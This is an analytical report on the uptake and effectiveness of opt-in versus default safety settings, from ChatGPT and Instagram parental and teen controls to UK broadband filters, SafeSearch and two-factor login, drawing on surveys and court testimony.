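These answers give a rough idea of how far publicity could raise uptake. If 43% of parents knew about the controls on video and image sharing apps and 29% used them, about two-thirds of those who knew were users. The true share may be closer to a half, because Ipsos asked all parents of social media users about awareness but asked only parents whose children used these apps about use. Either share is much higher than the quarter of informed chatbot users in the survey by Malki and colleagues who had turned off training on their chats. Telling every parent about the controls would probably not bring uptake to two-thirds, because parents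 who already know about them are likely to have gone looking for them, and some of the reported use is doubtful.

Many parents don't even know that their child uses a chatbot. The research company YouGov surveyed 1,138 parents and 970 children aged 11 to 17 in France in June 2026 for Interface, a Berlin non-profit. According to The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026), 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT every week, while 26% of parents thought their child did. Even if every parent who said yes was right, at least a third of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used these tools weekly had a parent who didn't know they did.

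The gap was smaller for older children. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 62% said they regularly used generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content), while 52% of parents thought their child did. At 16 and 17, the figures were 70% and 61%. By the same calculation, at least 16% of the users aged 13 to 15, and at least 12% of those aged 16 and 17, had parents who didn't know about it.

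FOSI found a similar pattern in its 2026 survey of more than 4,000 American and Australian families. Among the children, 38% said they had used generative AI in the past week, while 27% of parents said their child had.

Parents who don't know that their child uses ChatGPT have no reason to look for its parental controls. Publicity about the controls can still reach some of these parents by making them aware of ChatGPT. But in the French survey, 42% of parents said they had no support at all in helping their children use AI responsibly, so many parents would need more help than an announcement provides.

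### Parental controls on AI products

OpenAI has regularly announced new features for parents but does not seem to have said how many parents use them. For example, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI would notify parents whose children had broken its rules on violence. Only parents with a linked account get the notice, so if few have linked accounts, few will be notified, even in serious cases.

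Meta added its AI controls to its existing supervision programme. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), it promised parental controls for its AI, starting with Instagram in early 2026. By April, The American Bazaar (2026) had reported on a new tab that lists the topics a teenager has raised with the Meta AI chatbot over the past week on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. The tab sorts conversations into categories such as school, entertainment and health, but does not show the messages. A parent can open the health category and see, for instance, that it includes mental health.

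Parents get the tab only if they use supervision, so it can't reach a larger share of families than supervision does. The same is true of an Instagram feature that alerts parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm. Ortutay (2026) notes in *As Meta battles addiction claims in court* that the alerts go only to parents enrolled in the programme. Each new feature makes supervision more valuable to the families that have it and might attract some others, but Meta hasn't published how many teenagers these features cover.

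The closest thing to an uptake figure for a chatbot comes from Snapchat. Only linked parents can use the setting that controls whether a child can talk to My AI, the app's chatbot. The Senate figures therefore imply that in early 2024 at most 0.7% of Snapchat's young users had a parent who could have turned My AI off. The share whose parents did so must have been smaller, and perhaps much smaller if these parents changed settings as rarely as those on Instagram.

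Character.AI, a service for talking with fictional characters, has a parental tool called Parental Insights, and parents can manage a child's access to Google's Gemini chatbot through Family Link. It is not known how many families use either one to oversee a chatbot. The total number of Family Link users wouldn't show how many use it for Gemini, because parents also use it to manage phones and other apps.

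An uptake rate in the low single digits would be unsurprising for ChatGPT. Linking requires both the parent and the teenager to act, as it does on Snapchat, and many parents don't know their child uses ChatGPT. But lawsuits over teenage suicides have given ChatGPT's controls far more publicity than Discord's ever had, and Meta's announcement suggests that uptake can grow quickly from a low base. A rate above 10% is possible, but OpenAI has published nothing to support assuming one.

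Any figure OpenAI did publish would also leave out many children. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion. Children who use a parent's account are not counted among teenagers' accounts, so OpenAI could report that most teen accounts were linked to a parent's account while some of the youngest users had no protection designed for children.

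### Which families use controls

Parents supervise younger children more. In March 2026, the Angus Reid Institute (2026), a Canadian polling organisation, asked parents whose 10- to 17-year-olds use social media what limits they had in place, and grouped the parents by the age of their oldest child.

| Measure | Oldest child 10–12 | Oldest child 13–15 | Oldest child 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on certain apps | 77% | 63% | 36% |
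| Monitoring activity | 62% | 59% | 37% |
| Approval before downloading apps | 70% | 58% | 34% |

The youngest group contains only 56 parents, so its figures could be off by more than ten points, but the drop by age 16 is too large to be due to chance. The figures include household rules as well as software, so they don't measure how many families use any particular tool.

Some of the decline is good parenting, since a 17-year-old needs more privacy than a 10-year-old. But it means less supervision for the heaviest users of generative AI, who were 16- and 17-year-olds in the French survey. They are also old enough to resist an invitation to link accounts, and on ChatGPT they can end the link themselves.

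Fortune reports that in FOSI's 2025 survey, parents who reported lower screen time for their children were also more likely to have installed controls. The controls may have reduced screen time, or stricter parents may both limit screen time and install controls. If the second explanation is mostly right, opt-in controls go disproportionately to children who need them less.

Jessica Galissaire, a researcher at Interface, told The News International that parents with little digital knowledge or spare time could find controls particularly hard to set up. Poorer families may therefore use them less, but none of the surveys above breaks usage down by income, which would test this.

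### Meta's MYST study

Meta and the University of Chicago studied whether parental monitoring goes along with healthier use of social media. Their survey, Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), covered about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. Meta never published it. The findings came out in early 2026, when lawyers used the study in trials against the company in New Mexico and Los Angeles.

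MYST measured how attentive teenagers were to their own social media use and how well they felt able to control it. Neither parents' nor teenagers' reports of monitoring were associated with that outcome. The American Bazaar quotes the study's conclusion that "parental and household factors have little association" with teenagers' reported attentiveness. Teenagers going through stressful events were more likely to have trouble moderating their use.

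The Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study* draws its account of the New Mexico testimony mainly from Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist whom the state was paying as an expert witness. She said that one in three teenagers and one in ten parents reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms. She also told jurors that teenagers who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents who were trying to supervise them and get them to stop. Meta's lawyers in Los Angeles argued that MYST was about whether teenagers felt they used social media too much and did not measure addiction.

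The study can't show that parental controls don't work, though some reports treat it as evidence of that, because parents often step in after a problem has started. Suppose parents monitor 400 of 1,000 teenagers. Before the monitoring began, 120 of those 400 were struggling to control their use, compared with 90 of the other 600. If monitoring solves the problem for half of the 120, then 60 of the 400 monitored teenagers are still struggling. That is 15%, the same rate as among the 600 unmonitored teenagers. A survey taken at that point would find no association, even though monitoring had helped 60 teenagers. Lembke's description of parents struggling to get heavy users off the platforms is what one would expect in such a case.

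MYST also covered parental monitoring in general, which is much broader than Instagram's supervision setting. If uptake in the sample was similar to the insiders' estimate for 2022, fewer than 100 families would have had the setting on, which is a small group in which to detect a modest benefit. MYST also measured teenagers' sense of control over their use, so a null result has little bearing on a tool meant to keep strangers away or to warn a parent about self-harm.

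Gallup got a different result in a 2023 survey of 6,643 parents and 1,591 of their adolescent children. According to The 74's *5 Things Parents Should Know About Social Media’s Impact*, teenagers whose parents restricted their screen time spent 1.8 hours less a day on social media than those whose parents strongly disagreed with restricting it. Both results may be right, because a household rule can cut the hours teenagers spend online without changing how much control they feel.

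The Gallup figure doesn't prove cause and effect either, and it compares families at opposite ends of the range. The Institute for Family Studies, which worked with Gallup on the analysis, found that very heavy use was much less common among teenagers who had good self-control or whose parents restricted screen time, supervised them and had a strong relationship with them. Parents who do all of these things differ from other parents in many ways, and an app can do only a small part of what they do.

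## What did Instagram's internal figures show?

Instagram also has safety tools that teenagers can turn on without a parent. Two of them, Take a Break and Quiet Mode, are the best-documented case of a company moving protections from opt-in to default, because lawsuits forced Meta to hand over its internal counts. Hardly any teenagers used Take a Break while it was opt-in. According to a former employee, Meta's leadership refused to turn it on by default for fear that people would use Instagram less. In September 2024, Meta launched Teen Accounts, which have similar protections on by default.

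Take a Break launched on 7 December 2021. Once a teen turned it on, Instagram suggested stopping whenever a session passed a set length. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, describes the suggestion as a ten-minute pause. Quiet Mode, which followed in January 2023, silenced notifications and automatically replied to anyone who messaged the user. Neither tool locked users out of the app.

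### How many teenagers used the tools

On 25 August 2026, lawyers for the states suing Meta showed jurors in Oakland, California, internal documents showing uptake of 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, SBS reports. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) describes the 1.8% as the share of teens who used Take a Break "at one point". Neither report dates the figures, but the Quiet Mode figure can't be older than 2023.

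Other measures of Take a Break's use are lower still. George Volichenko was a data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, and one of his first tasks was to measure how many teenagers used the tool. He testified that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users adopted Instagram's features for limiting excessive use. His team got its lowest figure by counting only those who turned on Take a Break and then took the break.

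Meta also gave adoption rates in written answers to the people suing it. The *Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis* (2025) tabulates them. Christakis, a paediatrician, was an expert witness for the plaintiffs, but the rates are Meta's own.

| Tool | Rate | Who was counted | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a Break | Under 0.165% | Teens who turned it on and then took the break | 2022 or early 2023 | Stanciuc |
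| Take a Break | 0.45% | Not defined | January 2023 to September 2024 | Christakis |
| Take a Break | 1.8% | Teens who used it | Not given | SBS, NPR |
| Quiet Mode | 8.7% | Not defined | Not given, 2023 or later | SBS |
| Quiet Mode | 13.5% | Not defined | July 2023 to April 2024 | Christakis |

Christakis prints Meta's rates as fractions, such as 0.0045 for Take a Break, which are easy to misread. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, add percent signs to some fractions from the same table without converting them, which makes them a hundred times too small. For example, the share who used a button for rejecting recommended posts should be 2.9%, not 0.029%.

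The rates for Take a Break differ partly because one measures the teens who had the reminder on (1.8%) and another measures those who turned it on and took the break (0.165%). If both cover the same period, only about one in eleven teens with the reminder on followed it. That ratio is a guess because the periods may not match, but every rate is below 2%.

Meta's lawyers answered that even these tiny shares amount to hundreds of thousands of teenagers, according to *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* (Schenck, 2026). That may be true worldwide, but Instagram would need 100 million teenage users for 0.2% of them to be 200,000 people. An internal presentation that Chapman and Steinberg cite suggests it had only about 13 million in the United States, and 0.2% of those would be about 26,000.

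### What "more than 90 per cent" meant

Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced Take a Break in a blog post the day before he testified to Congress about social media's effects on young people. He wrote that in early tests, more than 90% of teens who set the reminders kept them on.

That figure is a retention rate. If 20 of 1,000 teens turn the tool on and 18 keep it on, retention is 90% and uptake is 1.8%. If 900 turn it on and 810 keep it on, retention is still 90%, but uptake is 81%. A parent who read the post could not tell which case was closer to the truth.

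The sentence was accurate and mentioned that the teens had set the reminders themselves, but it left out the share of teens who used the feature, which Meta had reason to know was small. Chapman and Steinberg cite a court filing in which the plaintiffs say Meta predicted before the launch that 99% of teens would not use Take a Break. In court, Mosseri agreed that parents had no way of knowing that only 1% or 2% of teens would use it, and that Meta had never disclosed the figure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*, points out that the retention and uptake figures are compatible and that Meta published only the flattering one.

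High retention is weak evidence that the tool helped even the few teens who used it, because a teen can leave the reminders on and dismiss every one.

### Why the tools stayed opt-in

Volichenko's team wanted Take a Break on by default. According to the legal news service MLex (2026), the team thought asking for this for all teenagers was unrealistic, so it proposed the change only for 13-year-olds who were just joining Instagram. Leadership refused even this smaller change because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", Volichenko said (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). The core metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products.

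According to SBS, Volichenko testified that leadership also did not approve turning on Quiet Mode by default for younger teens, and that few people found the feature because it was hard to find in the app. He said turning such features on for everyone would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement, and that managers feared having to explain a fall in the metrics to their own bosses.

Volichenko's account of why executives made the decision deserves some caution, because he quit unhappy after about 11 months, but internal documents support it. In a 2023 document quoted by MLex (2026), staff wrote that Instagram relied mainly on opt-in tools "to minimize harm to the ecosystem", and that this had been ineffective at reducing problematic use. Chapman and Steinberg report that Meta had expected the opt-in version of Take a Break, a tool meant to get teenagers off the app, to have no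 effect on time spent or revenue, which was part of why the tool was acceptable.

Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that the company knew fewer people would use the tools if they weren't on by default. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a deposition that "most people just use whatever the default setting or filter is".

Coverage of the trial gives no estimate of how much use Instagram would have lost by turning either tool on for everyone. Estimates for other protections suggest that such losses can be large. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm* (2025), a campaign group's summary of court filings, describes a 2020 estimate by Meta's growth team that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teens a year if it made teenagers' accounts private by default. According to Christakis,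 TikTok tested redesigned screen time tools and estimated that they would cut minors' daily use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

Meta later made teenagers' accounts private by default, and it cites this as proof that it accepts losing some users. It doesn't appear to have published how many teenage users it lost.

### Did teenagers want the tools?

Mosseri said of Take a Break that "most teens didn't want it," according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Meta's internal surveys allow a rough check of that claim. They found that 33% of teens were aware of Take a Break and 44% were aware of "Quiet Time", presumably Quiet Mode. Staff attributed the modest awareness to Instagram's limits on how often it told teenagers about the tools.

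With uptake at 1.8% and awareness at 33%, about 5% of the teens who knew about Take a Break used it. The share for Quiet Mode was about 20%. These estimates are valid only if the surveys and the counts come from about the same time, but they suggest that most teenagers would have remained unprotected even with more publicity.

This gives Mosseri's explanation some support, especially for Take a Break, because a pop-up that interrupts a video is easy to dislike. But most teens who knew about the tool may never have seen the switch, or may have meant to turn it on but put it off. In a survey of Instagram users in nine countries, which Chapman and Steinberg cite, 38% felt they had spent more time on Instagram than they liked, and almost 20% said they had a problem controlling their time. Those users weren't all teenagers, and wanting to use an app less is different from wanting reminders. Still,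 many more people wanted help with their time than the 1.8% who used the tool.

TikTok's figures show how much a default can affect the use of a tool like this. In early research, between 20% and 43% of TikTok users said they would use its screen time tools, but only 0.29% did. In March 2023 TikTok introduced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18. Christakis gives the limit's adoption rates from January 2024 to January 2025, alongside those of two tools that remained opt-in.

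| TikTok tool | Default | Lowest and highest monthly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Daily screen time limit | On for under-18s | 77.3% to 91.2% |
| Screen time breaks | Off | 1.4% to 1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | Off | 0.7% to 1.8% |

The tools differ, so the gap of roughly 80 points isn't purely a default effect. The daily limit is also weaker than it sounds, because a teen can continue past it by entering a passcode. But the difference in design could explain most of the gap only if teenagers liked limits far more than reminders. More likely, most of them kept each tool's default setting.

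### The move to Teen Accounts

Mosseri acknowledged that Take a Break had a "disappointingly low usage rate" at first, but said use had since improved significantly. He called the early figures "entirely moot" because the feature became a default in Teen Accounts in late 2024. He also objected to the lawyers' focus on one of the many tools Instagram had launched.

Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, replied that the change came only after the states sued in 2023. Fogu said instead that his team's meetings with Mosseri that year led to Teen Accounts. Both explanations can be true, since a lawsuit over opt-in tools gives executives a good reason to approve defaults they had rejected. The trial ended in a settlement, so no jury decided between them. *Lights out, Instagram off?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports the changes Meta agreed to in the settlement.

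Take a Break itself may not have become the default. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes tests in 2025 in which researchers and campaigners found no way to turn the tool on in Instagram's settings and were never prompted to. Meta's adoption figures for it end on 24 September 2024, a week after Teen Accounts launched. By default, teenagers now get a notification to leave the app after 60 minutes in a day, which they can snooze until the next day. Mosseri probably meant this reminder. Quiet Mode has a closer successor, "sleep mode", which mutes notifications and answers messages automatically between 10 pm and 7 am.

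Teen Accounts also start with stricter settings for privacy and content. The account is private, so the teen has to approve new followers. Only people the teen follows or is connected to can send messages. The filters for sensitive content in recommendations and for offensive words in comments and message requests are on their strictest settings. The privacy default covers new and existing accounts for under-16s, but only new accounts for 16- and 17-year-olds.

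Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen any of these settings. Older teens can generally change the settings themselves unless a parent supervises the account, so for them the protections are opt-out. Meta later added a content standard modelled on films rated suitable from age 13, and under-18s need a parent's permission to opt out of it.

### What the 97% figure means

Meta wrote in 2025 that 97% of American teens aged 13 to 15 had stayed in the Instagram restrictions since the company introduced them (*Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*).

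If the count is right, Meta got far more teenagers to keep protections on than it had with opt-in tools. But the gap between 1.8% and 97% doesn't measure the effect of defaults, because the 1.8% is for one reminder that teenagers controlled themselves, while the 97% is for a set of protections that they couldn't turn off on their own.

Because teens aged 13 to 15 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, the 97% retention rate is also poor evidence that they approve of them. If 600 out of 1,000 teens wanted to loosen at least one setting, but only one in twenty of those 600 got permission, 30 would leave the restrictions and 970 would stay. Retention would be 97% even though most of the group wanted a change. It would also be 97% if only 30 teens wanted a change and all of them got permission.

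Getting permission also takes work. According to Christakis, a parent must first enrol in Instagram's supervision programme, and few parents do. Some teens will never ask because they expect a no or don't want a parent looking at their account. Others can avoid the restrictions by signing up with an adult's date of birth, and they would not be counted among the 3% who left.

The retention rate is slightly more informative about parents, because some of them presumably refused when their children asked. In a survey that Ipsos ran for Meta, 94% of American parents said Teen Accounts were helpful for parents. Meta paid for the survey, and a parent can find something helpful without thinking it goes far enough, but the survey is still better evidence of parents' approval than the retention rate.

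Outsiders would learn more about what teenagers accept from a retention rate for 16- and 17-year-olds, because most of them can loosen the settings without asking anyone. It would be especially useful to compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds. If 97% of 15-year-olds and 90% of 16-year-olds kept a setting, the lock would be making little difference. A fall to 50% would suggest that the lock had been keeping the setting on for many teenagers who didn't want it. Meta could make this comparison for each setting from its own records, but when it answered the plaintiffs' questions about adoption, it gave no rate for Teen Accounts.

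### Do the default protections work?

A setting can stay on for nearly every teenager and still do little. The testers behind the Fairplay report included Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who later testified at the Oakland trial, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy. In March 2025, and again in June and July, they tested 47 safety features that Meta had announced for Instagram, using accounts they had set up to pose as teenagers, parents and hostile strangers.

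Thirty of the 47 features (64%) received a red rating, meaning that the feature was no longer available, was ineffective, or was easy to get around in under three minutes. Nine received yellow because they gave some protection but had serious limits, and eight received green. A feature that worked but was off by default could receive yellow at best.

The 64% includes nine red features that seemed to have been discontinued, because the testers worked from Meta's list of past announcements. Without those nine, 21 of 38 were red, or 55%. Several of the groups behind the report are campaigning for stricter laws, and the testers didn't try to measure how often real teenagers run into these failures. But they recorded their screens, and a few test accounts are enough to show that a filter can fail.

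The content protections did worst, with all eight rated red. Even with the strictest filter on, Instagram recommended to the test accounts videos of people being hit by cars and posts promoting self-harm. Meta had blocked searches for one hashtag linked to eating disorders, but when the testers typed only part of it, Instagram suggested alternatives that led to similar material. The summary of topics for parents left out the harmful categories, so a parent supervising one of these accounts would have seen no sign of this material.

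The protections against unwanted contact did somewhat better. In March, testers could use an adult's account to message a teen who did not follow it, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta had fixed this by June, but Instagram still recommended unknown adults for teenagers to follow, and those adults could message any teen who followed them. The word filter also let through an obscene message from one Teen Account to another that told the recipient to kill herself. According to *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*, Meta replied that the filter was meant only for message requests. That may explain why the filter missed the message, but a parent who had read that Teen Accounts filter offensive words would probably have expected the filter to cover other messages too.

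Five of the seven time-management features were rated red. The testers never received the late-night prompts Meta had promised, even after long sessions, and a teen who wanted notifications only for friends' messages had to go through 50 switches on ten screens. Quiet Mode, however, generally worked.

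## What happens when filters and account security are switched on for everyone?

In January 2015 the British broadband company Sky began turning on a web filter for customers who ignored an email asking whether they wanted one. Only 3% of its existing customers had turned on the filter themselves. By that summer, 62% of the customers Sky had contacted had parental controls on. Google and Microsoft have made similar changes to image search and login security.

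Instagram's figures don't show whether harm falls when more people use safety settings. Evidence from login security and home web filters helps answer that question, though none of these products is a chatbot. Wider use of login security probably does reduce harm, but researchers have found little sign that wider use of home web filters does.

### Home broadband filters in Britain

A broadband filter runs on the provider's network, so it covers every device on the home connection but not a phone using mobile data. In 2013 David Cameron, then prime minister, said customers should face an "unavoidable decision" about filters, according to the BBC's *Sky switches on 'porn filter' by default*. The four largest providers agreed to ask their customers whether they wanted filters, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, published the results.

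The table's figures for new customers come from *Ofcom report shows consumers don’t want filters*, a summary of Ofcom's 2014 report by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group. The figures for all customers come from ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015).

| Provider | New customers with filters on, 2014 report | All customers with filters on, June 2015 |
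|---|---|---|
| BT | 5% | 6% |
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12% |

In June 2015, filter use was highest at Sky, which switched filters on for people who didn't answer, and lowest at BT, which refused to switch them on or off for anyone. The providers differed in more than their defaults, so the gaps between them don't show the effect of defaults alone.

Virgin Media's engineers often skipped the filter question to save time when installing broadband, and about 65% of new customers never saw it, according to a 2014 BBC article archived by News Sniffer. If the 4% take-up figure covers all new customers, about 11% of those who were asked chose the filters.

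BT told the BBC that 36% of its households with children had parental controls on, against 6% of all its customers. If both figures cover the same controls at the same time, at most one BT customer in six had children at home. That seems low, so BT may have counted other kinds of parental control in the 36%, or measured it at another time.

It is also unclear what customers saw. ISPreview says all four providers presented the question with "yes" already ticked. If so, about 95% of BT's new customers unticked the box, which would be an unusually large share to reject a default. Sky says its rivals simply asked people to choose, which fits the low figures better. TalkTalk certainly used a pre-ticked box, and credited the box for its higher uptake.

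Changes within one company are better evidence. When TalkTalk introduced its filter as an active choice, 20% of customers turned it on. After it pre-ticked the box, 36% of new customers had the filter on.

### Sky's switch to default-on

Sky launched its filter, Broadband Shield, in November 2013. In a July update, Sky (2015) reported that fewer than 5% of existing customers engaged when it first emailed to ask whether they wanted the filter. Sky emailed again in January 2015, but this time it turned the filter on for anyone who didn't reply. The first time someone in the home tried to open a blocked site, the account holder could change the settings or turn the filter off.

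In a December announcement, Sky (2015) cited Ofcom's finding that 70% of the customers it had contacted now used some form of filtering. That includes people who kept only the protection against malware and fraudulent sites. 62% used parental controls, compared with the 3% who had chosen the filter for themselves.

Sky's increase was much larger than TalkTalk's, probably because most of the people Sky emailed ignored the message, whereas TalkTalk's new customers saw the box as they signed up. In the model of uptake used earlier, a default has more effect when fewer people notice the setting.

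The 62% includes customers who replied to say they wanted the filter, so it isn't a pure retention rate. It also doesn't measure how many families wanted one. The technology site Neowin reports that under 40% of Sky's account holders had children under 18. If that was also true of the customers Sky contacted, more than 22% of them had parental controls on without having a child under 18, which is over a third of those with the controls on. Some may have had grandchildren in mind, but many probably never noticed the filter or didn't mind it.

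Sky contacted millions of customers about the change, and only 27 phoned about it. This is weak evidence that people were happy with the filter, because more than a third of the customers contacted had no parental controls on afterwards, and almost none of them had needed to phone. The low number of calls suggests that Sky had made the filter easy to refuse.

The Open Rights Group objected that filtering homes without children doesn't give people an informed choice, and that a filter can give parents a false sense of security. Filters also block some harmless sites. Recombu reports that BT received eight requests from site owners to reclassify their sites, six of them justified, and that Sky received many more. Silicon UK's *Ofcom Reports On Successful Implementation Of ‘Porn Filters’* says none of the providers offered site owners a dedicated way to check how the filter classed their site.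 A count of customers' complaints misses the harm to site owners, who may not be customers.

In July 2016, Sky made the filter the default for new customers too (Sky, 2016). Across the country, 21% of parents with children aged 5 to 15 said they used a provider's filter in 2014, and 26% in 2015. By 2017 the share was 37%, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Reveals UK Attitudes Toward Network Level Filtering by ISPs* (2017). Most parents still didn't use one, or didn't know they did. Among those who had decided against a filter in 2015, about half said they preferred to talk to their children and use other methods, and four in ten trusted their child to be sensible.

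### Did the home filters protect children?

Sky published nothing on whether children saw less pornography after the switch. The best evidence comes from two papers by University of Oxford researchers Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash, who compared children in homes with and without filters.

In *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents*, Przybylski and Nash used Ofcom's 2015 interviews with 515 children aged 12 to 15 and their parents. Of the parents, 115 used a broadband filter, 277 did not and 123 didn't know. The children said whether they had been through any of seven kinds of bad experience online in the past year. Children whose parents used a filter were no less likely to report one.

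Przybylski and Nash go too far in calling this convincing evidence that the filters were not effective in their sample. Only 2% of the children, or about ten of them, had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable, the main thing such a filter is meant to prevent. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. A website filter could hardly prevent several of the other experiences, such as someone using the child's password or a stranger making contact.

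The second paper, Przybylski and Nash's *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, is more informative because children were asked directly about sexual images. It first analysed 2010 data on 13,176 children aged 11 to 16 from across Europe. In homes without filters, 23% of children had seen sexual images online in the past year, compared with 16% in homes with filters. Taken at face value, that is one fewer child exposed for every 15 households that filter.

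Part of that gap comes from the children's ages. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use filters as parents of 16-year-olds, and 11-year-olds were much less likely to have seen sexual images (7.5% compared with 35.4%). If the six age groups were equally large and filters did nothing, the age pattern would produce a gap of about 3 percentage points. The remaining 4 points or so would mean one fewer child exposed for about every 25 households.

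Przybylski and Nash had decided that filters were worthwhile only if fewer than ten households had to use them to protect one child. They borrowed that standard from medicine, where treating a patient can be expensive or risky. Filters place little burden on a household, so many parents might accept 25 households per child protected, though a teenager who can't reach a site about sexual health might not.

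They then surveyed 1,004 British children aged 14 and 15, along with their parents, and published their analysis plan before collecting the data. This time, 39% of the children had seen sexual images in the past six months, whether or not their parents used filters. Children in homes with filters were more likely to have seen violent pornography, at 14% against 7%.

Filters are unlikely to lead children to violent pornography. Some parents probably stepped in only after finding out what their child had been watching, as may also have happened in Meta's MYST study of parental monitoring. The British sample is also small enough that the true difference in overall exposure could be about six points in either direction, so it doesn't rule out the 4-point benefit that remained in the European data, though it does make a large benefit unlikely.

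The poor results seem more likely to come from children getting online in other ways, such as through friends' phones and connections outside the home, than from children who know how to get around filters. In Ofcom's 2015 survey, about one in ten 12 to 15-year-olds said they knew how to disable a filter, and only 1% said they had used a proxy site or a VPN, which hide the site a person is visiting. In their first paper, Przybylski and Nash found no sign that filters worked better for children who lacked such skills.

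Both papers call for a randomised trial. Sky could have run one in 2015 by switching the filter on for a random half of the customers who ignored its email, and for the other half a few months later.

### Google SafeSearch

Google's SafeSearch filter has three settings. The strictest hides explicit results, meaning pornography, graphic violence and gore. The middle setting shows these results but blurs the images. When SafeSearch is off, explicit results appear unblurred.

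Adults used to see unfiltered Google search results unless they turned SafeSearch on. In February 2023 Google announced that it would blur explicit images by default, according to 9to5Google's *Google Search will blur explicit images by default for everyone* (2023). It finished the change later that year. Google notifies people when it turns the blur on. They can click to see a particular image or turn the blur off altogether, according to Digital Watch's *Google implements default SafeSearch to blur explicit imagery in search results*.

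Children get more protection, in principle. The full filter was already the default for signed-in users under 18, according to PetaPixel's *Google Will Soon Blur ‘Explicit’ Results in Image Search by Default* (2023). But a child who is signed out or using a parent's account gets the adult default and can remove the blur with a click.

Users may be able to turn off a filter that is on by default. The home internet connection is where a child is more likely to encounter a filter they can't turn off. Sky's Broadband Shield, for example, includes safe search, as Internet Matters' *Broadband Shield* explains, and the account holder controls its settings.

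Google doesn't appear to have published how many people turned the blur off, how many complained, or whether fewer people now see unwanted images.

### Two-factor login at Twitter and Google

Two-factor login requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Security experts have recommended it for years, but very few people turn it on by themselves.

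Twitter, now X, is unusual in having published how many accounts use two-factor login. SecurityWeek reported that 2.3% of active accounts had it on in the second half of 2020. A year later the rate was 2.6%, according to X's *Account Security*. X points out that the last six months brought a 6.3% increase, but that is relative to a very small base. If the rate kept rising by 0.3 percentage points a year, half of all accounts would be protected by about 2180.

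Mardini and Kim (2021) announced in *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* that Google would automatically enrol another 150 million people in two-factor login by the end of 2021 and require 2 million YouTube creators to turn it on. By February 2022, Google had enrolled more than 150 million people. Kim (2022) reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that compromised accounts had decreased by 50% among them.

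Kim's wording suggests that these accounts were broken into half as often as before. SC Magazine and 9to5Google both describe the 50% figure as a comparison with accounts that Google had not enrolled, which would be weaker evidence. Google sensibly enrolled only accounts with suitable backup methods, to reduce the risk of locking people out, but this creates a selection effect.

Suppose hackers break into 100 of every million accounts not enrolled in two-factor login in a year. Enrolled users, who have set up a backup phone number, may be more careful in general, so perhaps only 75 per million of their accounts would have been compromised without two-factor login. If two-factor login cuts that to 50, enrolled accounts are compromised half as often as the others, but two-factor login has reduced their risk by only a third.

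Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* notes that Google didn't disclose the number of compromised accounts. Google also doesn't seem to have published how many people turned the protection off or lost access to their accounts. The change was far from universal, since Kim says billions of people use Google's products, and 150 million is at most about 7.5% of them.

### Microsoft's security defaults

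Microsoft has published more than Google, and it has tried both a requirement and a default. Since 2013 it has required a second factor on every consumer account, such as those for Outlook.com and Xbox. The second factor can be a phone number or another email address, and new users who haven't added one within 60 days can't sign in until they do. Uptake is therefore 100% among accounts more than 60 days old, and Microsoft reports that account hacking fell by more than 80%.

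Customer retention improved by more than 5%, although staff had feared that the rule would annoy people and drive them away. Lockouts also seem to have become less of a problem. Before the rule, only 16% of people who forgot their password got back into their account. Afterwards, more than 90% did so without help, because Microsoft now had a phone number or email address it could use to check their identity.

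These are comparisons over time, and the second factor wasn't the only change. Microsoft also began forcing people to change their passwords when it found that criminals had them (Weinert, 2020, *Introducing security defaults*). Still, requiring a second factor seems unlikely to have done users much harm if account recovery improved this much.

Microsoft couldn't impose the same rule on businesses because each organisation's administrator controlled its login policy. The company first tried promotion, then a price cut, and then a default setting.

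| Period | What Microsoft did | Business users with two-factor login |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Promoted it as an opt-in protection | 0.7% |
| 2018–19 | Made it free for all customers | 1.8% |
| From 2019 | Turned it on by default for new organisations | Over 25% |
| From 2022 | Extended the default to existing organisations | Just over 37% by November 2023 |

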